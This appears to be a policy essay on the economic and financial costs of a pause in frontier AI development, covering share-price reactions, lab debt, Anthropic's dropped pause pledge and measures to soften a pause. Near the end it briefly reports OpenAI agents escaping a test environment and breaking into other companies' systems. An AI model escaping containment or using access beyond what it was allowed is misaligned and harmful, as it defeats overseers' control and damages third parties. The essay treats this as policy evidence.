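Bivens has become more worried over time. In the earlier briefing, he judged that AI investment and the spending encouraged by rising share prices together added nearly one percentage point to growth, and that losing both quickly could come close to causing a recession. In a later summary, the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, he put the combined boost at more than a point and called both parts fragile. He thinks a fall in share prices would almost certainly end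 much of the investment too, since companies are building data centers only because they expect future profits.

Chinn gives a milder estimate in Econbrowser, where he finds that a stock market drop of about $3 trillion would slow consumption without making growth negative. He describes this as roughly the consensus. However, McCluskey's figure is nearly seven times larger, and Chinn himself concludes "So who knows" after adding that a disorderly fall would make people more uncertain and so reduce spending further.

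Chinn also expects a fall in imports to offset nearly all of the lost investment. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the lost investment was in houses that American workers had been building with mostly American materials. The enormous scale of AI investment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that losing it would ruin America, though the two claims are often made together.

Governments could replace some of the lost spending. Bivens recommends the usual remedies for a recession: lower interest rates from the Fed and money from Congress for struggling families. Inflation, which was 3.8% in October 2026 according to Brown, could limit the rate cuts. But a pause would itself reduce demand and ease prices for chips and electricity, which might give the Fed more room to cut.

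### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Investors have had one brief chance to react to talk of a slowdown, when markets reopened on Monday 14 September. On the Saturday, Dario Amodei had called for stronger safety measures and slower development after alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks. Sam Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed him.

By late morning in New York, Nvidia had fallen more than 3% and the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell between 5% and 6% each, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). A widely used index of semiconductor shares was down almost 6%. Yet Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%.

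Chip shares ended the day lower, though some had recovered a little. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 6%, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 1.2%. The gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were recorded in the morning and may have disappeared by the close.

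Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI, fell 13%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time, so SoftBank's shares were one of the closest substitutes investors could sell. The fall fits McCluskey's prediction that labs would lose the most. SoftBank also borrows heavily, which would magnify any fall.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that hyperscalers might gain from a slowdown in AI progress because they could stop adding data centers and collect the income from those they had already built. Amazon's cash flow surged in a similar way after the pandemic, when it stopped building so many warehouses. Chipmakers and neoclouds could not gain this way, because they would lose sales when hyperscalers cut their spending.

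This is hard to reconcile with McCluskey's 34% fall for hyperscalers. Suppose that a pause would cut chipmakers' share prices by 56%, and that Nvidia fell 3.3% only because investors thought a pause had become more likely. The perceived chance would then have risen by about six percentage points. That should have taken about 2% off hyperscalers, but three of the largest were rising that morning. The whole market should have fallen by about 1.6%, more than three times the Nasdaq fund's loss. Either investors were thinking about something much milder than McCluskey's pause, or they don't believe that hyperscalers' value depends so heavily on future models.

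They were probably thinking about something milder than a halt. Amodei and Altman wanted slower progress, and no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Luria doubted that any slowdown was real, arguing that either every lab would agree to slow down or none would. President Trump called the concerns a hoax, which must have made government action seem less likely. The analyst Dan Ives suggested that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could catch up, and he pointed out that China was not slowing.

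Investors also had other reasons to sell that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel because of attacks in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Fed to raise interest rates that week. These factors could explain a fall in the whole market, and higher rates are especially bad for neoclouds that need to borrow. But these factors don't easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose while chipmakers fell. The split between the two groups is therefore better evidence of how a slowdown would affect share prices than the size of either move.

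If Luria is right, a halt would leave Google and Meta with more cash to honor their guarantees on AI loans, and Nvidia and Broadcom with less. But hyperscalers would save less than Luria's comparison suggests, because they would still have to pay for the leases and contracts they have already signed.

The share moves happened and reversed in a month when companies sold very little AI debt, but the causes of that credit squeeze had been building since the summer. One day's trading can't show whether talk of a slowdown made the squeeze worse.

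### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. This is the closest thing so far to a government halt at a frontier lab, though it took finished models away from customers, which a training pause would not do.

The withdrawal's effect on share prices is difficult to isolate. Anthropic was still a private company, so most investors could react only by trading shares in companies with other large businesses, such as Amazon and Google. Share prices fell around the world during the withdrawal, and Fortune reported on 23 June that SpaceX had lost $400 billion of its value. But Fortune attributed the fall to changed expectations about the Fed, and it came 11 days after the withdrawal began, so it is weak evidence of the withdrawal's effect, even though SpaceX rents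 computing power to Anthropic.

Credit markets offer a slightly better clue. AI debt sales peaked in June. Some of those deals must have closed before 12 June, but lenders showed no visible loss of confidence over the month as a whole. Anthropic did not suffer lasting harm either. Its revenue kept growing quickly after the models returned, and its record share sale went ahead in November.

Investors had good reasons to stay calm that would not apply in a pause. The order covered only Anthropic, and customers could switch to its older models or to rival labs. It also lasted less than three weeks, which was too short for a developer to miss a loan payment or for a lab to cancel a lease.

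## Do the financial costs make a pause unwise, or a promise to pause hard to believe?

Because so much money depends on AI, some people argue that a pause would cost too much to be wise. Others argue that nobody would carry one out, even if it were wise, because too many companies and investors would lose by it. These claims need different evidence. Whether a pause is wise depends mostly on how dangerous AI is, which nobody can learn from financial data. A lab's contracts, owners and rivals matter much more to whether it would keep a promise to stop.

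### How much risk a pause would have to remove

A cost counts against a pause without ruling it out. On a simple test, a pause is worthwhile if it prevents more expected damage than it causes:

reduction in risk × cost of the disaster > cost of the pause

Suppose a pause costs $2.4 trillion in lost output. That is about 7% of what the United States produces in a year, much more than the 1% to 2% loss of demand estimated earlier. Suppose also that the disaster a pause might prevent would cost $120 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Since $2.4 trillion is 2% of $120 trillion, the pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than two percentage points, for example from 10% to 7%.

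The result depends heavily on how likely people think AI is to destroy humanity, and also on the estimated financial cost of a pause. Dario Amodei has put the risk at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. At 10%, the pause would have to remove a fifth of the risk to justify its cost, and at 25% only about a twelfth. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject this pause even if it would eliminate the risk, because that would be worth only $1.2 trillion. If a banking crisis raised the cost to $12 trillion, the pause would have to cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible for anyone who puts the risk at 10%.

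However, $120 trillion is far too low a figure for human extinction, which would kill everyone and end all future output. A loss ten times as large would lower the threshold to 0.2 points.

An AI disaster would also be a financial shock. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so lenders and shareholders could face enormous uninsured losses. Considering only the costs of a pause therefore gives an incomplete picture of the risks to financial stability.

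### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the good AI might have done during the pause, such as finding medical treatments sooner or making workers more productive. Peter McCluskey's model on Bayesian Investor puts AI companies' lost future revenue at $112 trillion, and adding that to the cost would raise the threshold from 2 points to 95. That figure greatly overstates the loss, because companies have to spend money to earn revenue and because most of the shortfall in the model comes from moderate regulation after the pause. Anyone who expects AI to create that much wealth should also count it among the things a disaster would destroy, though a delay would still do more harm if AI's benefits were larger.

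A pause might also only postpone the danger. With a 10% chance of a $120 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $12 trillion. Delaying that risk by two years saves about $700 billion at a discount rate of 3%, less than a third of what the pause costs. A pause is worth more than that only if it produces a lasting improvement, such as safer training methods or effective government supervision.

How much safety researchers could achieve in two years depends on when the pause happens. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have changed nothing. The commentator now thinks an extra six months could be decisive, because they have seen how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers.

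Governments might need more than one pause. If the first pause cut the risk by three percentage points and the second by one, the first would be worth $3.6 trillion and the second only $1.2 trillion, which is half of what the second would cost. After one pause, lenders would probably also charge more to cover the possibility of another.

Finally, a pause might not lower the risk, and one that raised it would be unwise even if it cost nothing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious objection to one lab pausing alone. It is weaker against a pause at all frontier labs, although developers of open-weight models or countries outside the agreement could still catch up.

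### Paper losses and lost output

Opponents of a pause can point to possible falls in share prices that are many times larger than any likely fall in output, but adding the two together would count some losses twice. If a share in a data center company falls from $100 to $60, its owner is $40 poorer, but the buildings and chips still exist and the next owner pays $40 less for a stake in them. Part of the fall may reflect a real loss, such as computing services that the company would have sold in 2030 and now won't, but the fall in output already includes those lost services.

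Leicht makes a similar point about a crash. Much of the money committed to AI is for data centers that haven't been built and chips that haven't shipped, and other companies could use most of the finished sites, which are much easier to convert than a closed car factory. Leicht concedes that AI assets would lose a lot of value before anyone put them to new uses.

Paper losses can still lead to real ones. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a set of proposals for Congress from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, notes that American households lost $17 trillion of wealth between 2007 and early 2009. Nearly nine million people lost their jobs and ten million lost their homes. Much of the wealth came back when prices recovered, but the work that unemployed people would have done was permanently lost. A cost-benefit test should therefore count the output lost when households and lenders cut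 back, but not the whole fall in share prices.

It may also matter who loses. People who bought Anthropic's shares did so after the company had warned them that its technology could be catastrophic, so they have a weaker claim to protection than an electrician who loses a job.

### Does waiting make a pause more expensive?

Companies are borrowing more and committing to spend more on AI each year, so the cost of a pause is probably rising. If it rose by 30% a year, the $2.4 trillion pause would cost about $4.1 trillion in two years, and the reduction in risk needed to justify it would rise from 2 points to 3.4. A pause that seems too expensive today will probably seem even more so in 2028, which gives anyone who thinks the world will eventually need one a reason to start sooner.

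But waiting also gives people time to learn whether they need a pause. If there is a 40% chance that they will need one, waiting two years has an expected cost of about $1.6 trillion, compared with a certain $2.4 trillion for pausing now. Pausing now is cheaper only if the chance is above about 60%. This comparison leaves out the danger during those two years, which is the main reason for stopping early.

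The cost of a pause also doesn't have to keep rising. Borrowers gradually repay their loans, and half-built sites, which are the most fragile, become finished ones with tenants. If construction slowed for ordinary commercial reasons, a pause in 2030 could do less damage than one in 2027. McCluskey thinks it is not quite time for a pause, but that preparing for one is becoming "somewhat urgent". On these numbers, preparing is attractive because it costs very little compared with either choice.

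### Why a lab might want to look too big to pause

A firm assurance that governments will never pause AI could create moral hazard, much as the prospect of a bailout does. Suppose lenders charge an extra percentage point of interest because a pause is possible. On the $8 billion loan in the earlier example, that costs the developer $80 million a year. If a government ruled out a pause and lenders believed it, the extra charge would disappear, developers would borrow more, and a later pause would do more harm and so be harder to carry out.

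A lab might encourage this belief because seeming indispensable helps it raise money and keep political support, as Leicht argues of OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company's investments, and Sam Altman soon distanced himself from the idea. Leicht thinks the remark did lasting damage because seeming indispensable helps a company most when nobody says it openly. Once people openly discuss a rescue, they start asking why an industry important enough to save has missed its revenue targets.

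Leicht also expects a bailout to be politically dangerous because AI is unpopular. Deciding not to pause is easier, since it needs no public money and no vote in Congress. A lab could therefore become too big to pause long before the government would be willing to bail it out.

Some financiers already treat government money as a possible source of funding. Ramzanali cites J.P. Morgan analysts who worked out how various markets could pay for the AI buildout and labeled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". Myers West says a bailout has arguably begun, citing as one example a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centers. But helping to supply electricity is very different from promising to cover AI loans. There is also no public evidence that any lab has borrowed money to make itself harder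 to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has already made a promise to pause and withdrawn it. In September 2023, the company pledged to pause developing and releasing its models if they were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, reports that Anthropic also reserved the right to change the policy if other developers didn't match it.

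In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge with a list of things it would do alone and a more demanding list for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control and Anthropic's protections are worse. Neither situation is likely in a close race with secretive rivals.

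Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post that doesn't mention investors or debt. The company said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they were a weak basis for persuading others to act. It also said that American politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that some safeguards, such as protecting models from the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

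*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives a more financial explanation. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. By June it was worth $965 billion. The research firm PitchBook thought that price made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is five to nearly seven times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A long pause would therefore greatly weaken the case for owning the shares. But rivals were also improving as Anthropic's value rose, so the timing can't show whether financial or competitive pressure mattered more.

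The essay adds that GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning, on the grounds that an honest limit is better than a promise nobody will keep. GovAI also warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now follow its retreat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher reaction from many outsiders, who now expect some safety effort from Anthropic but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

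Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to block a pause. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. Investors can still apply pressure by selling, since a lower share price makes it harder to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

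The founders could therefore keep a promise to pause, but outsiders would struggle to force them to. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board can also change the scaling policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May. One of them strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the trust demand external reviews of the company's risk reports. These reviews of existing models are useful, but they don't give the trust power to stop the next training run.

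### Fear of rivals or fear of losses?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a slowdown at the time. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but did not mention loans, contracts or shareholders.

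OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. The signers included several chief scientists, but only about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes.

Even if money is the real obstacle to pausing, a lab has some reason to blame its rivals, because that sounds more responsible than citing its finances. The fear of falling behind and the fear of losing money also overlap, since a lab that falls behind loses customers. But the two fears have different implications for an agreement under which every lab stops.

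Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Large fixed payments can change the game. The table gives invented scores for one of two labs, combining its profits with the value it places on safety. In the last column, a lab that pauses loses three points because it must still pay for computing power it can no longer use profitably.

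| Outcome | Score without fixed payments | Score with fixed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs continue | 5 | 5 |
| Both labs pause | 7 | 4 |
| This lab continues, its rival pauses | 9 | 9 |
| This lab pauses, its rival continues | 1 | −2 |

Without the payments, both labs would gain from an enforceable agreement to pause, because each would get 7 instead of 5. With the payments, both would rather continue, even if a treaty removed all fear of rivals. Rivalry alone can keep a lab from pausing on its own, but heavy financial commitments can also make labs oppose a joint pause.

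For now, rivalry seems to be a bigger obstacle to a pause than the financial costs, at least at Anthropic. The company probably gave up its pledge before making most of its current commitments. Outside tallies put those commitments at a little over $380 billion in June and $895 billion in November. Only days after filing confidentially to go public, the company also called for an option to pause. The proposal depended on global competitors agreeing and on the deal being enforceable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

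Anthropic has also shown that it will give up money on principle. It lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its models without restrictions, and told a court that billions in revenue were at risk. But a long pause would cost Anthropic far more than losing that contract did, and the company gives up very little money by calling for one.

OpenAI has gone further than a public call. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Mowshowitz describes the halt as at least partial. The halt shows that a lab will stop to fix an urgent fault, but not that it would stop for two years while its rivals continued.

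Even a promise to slow down can have a commercial cost. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges the two companies made in September worried some of their startup customers.

A government doesn't need to rely on a lab's promise. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company suspended them within hours. But a government might struggle to maintain a long pause. McCluskey expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken the pause, and voters worried about their jobs to press strongly for keeping it. If lenders expected the government to let training resume early, they would be more patient with borrowers, which could soften the financial shock.

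### Ways to make a pause cheaper

Advance notice of a pause would let developers cancel projects before spending much on them. It would also let them rush to start their largest training runs before the deadline, which could bring forward the danger the pause was supposed to prevent. A government could limit training runs during the notice period, but developers would have less time to adjust to that limit. After a serious accident, the government might not have time to give notice.

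A government could also restrict training but not inference, which would let labs keep most of their current income. But the two are hard to tell apart, because chips that serve customers can also run experiments or produce training data. Labs also use inference in development, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. A ban on final training runs alone would cost little, because it would idle perhaps 5% of OpenAI's computing power, but it would leave most research untouched.

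Labs, suppliers and lenders could agree in advance on what happens if a government orders a halt. In the earlier example, the developer owed $1.19 billion a year, and a training pause cut its rental income to $960 million. If its loan let it pay only interest during the halt, it would owe $640 million a year, and its rental income would be 1.5 times that. The developer would still owe the full $8 billion when the pause ended, but the chips securing the loan would be older, so the lender would probably demand a higher interest rate from the start.

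Similar clauses could suspend a lab's minimum payments, though its supplier would then bear the loss. Suppliers would have little reason to add such clauses to contracts they have already signed. A clause covering only government orders wouldn't help a lab that chose to stop, and it might tempt a lab short of money to lobby for an order.

The capital requirements and concentration limits that Vamvakidis and Wu recommend would strengthen banks before a pause. A bank required to hold $15 of capital against every $100 of AI loans, instead of $10, could lose 50% more on those loans before that capital ran out. A concentration limit would cap its lending to any one industry. Introducing such rules suddenly could cut off credit to half-built sites, and stricter rules for banks could push more lending to private credit funds. The IMF also wants to limit leverage at those funds, but regulators usually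 have less control over them than over banks.

During a pause, central banks could lend to sound banks that had run short of cash. Announcing this on the same day as the pause might reassure lenders enough that few banks needed the money. But it would be hard to tell which banks were sound, because the value of their data center loans would depend on how long the pause lasted. Many of the funds that hold the riskiest AI debt can't normally borrow from a central bank. Lending to them could stop a panic, but it would encourage them to take similar risks again.

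Ramzanali suggests that after a crash, governments could buy data centers from bankrupt owners and turn them into a publicly run cloud computing service. National laboratories could operate it for researchers. The plan would also suit a pause, because it would put idle chips to use and public ownership would make it easier to check that nobody was using them to train a frontier model.

It would do less for lenders. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies or the financial firms behind them, and warns public bidders not to drive up prices. If a government bought the $10 billion site from the earlier example for $5 billion, the site's lenders would still lose $3 billion. A price of $8 billion would repay them in full but would be a bailout. Bankruptcy sales can also take months, which is too slow to stop a panic.

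Ramzanali would also expand unemployment insurance, as Congress did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Weekly claims rose from 2 million to 30 million during that period, and the program cost $120 billion a month at its peak. A pause would probably put far fewer people out of work than the pandemic did. Paying them benefits would limit the fall in spending without rewarding anyone for lending too much, though it wouldn't repair a bank's balance sheet. Outdated computer systems delayed many payments during the pandemic, so Ramzanali wants Congress to replace those systems before the next crisis.
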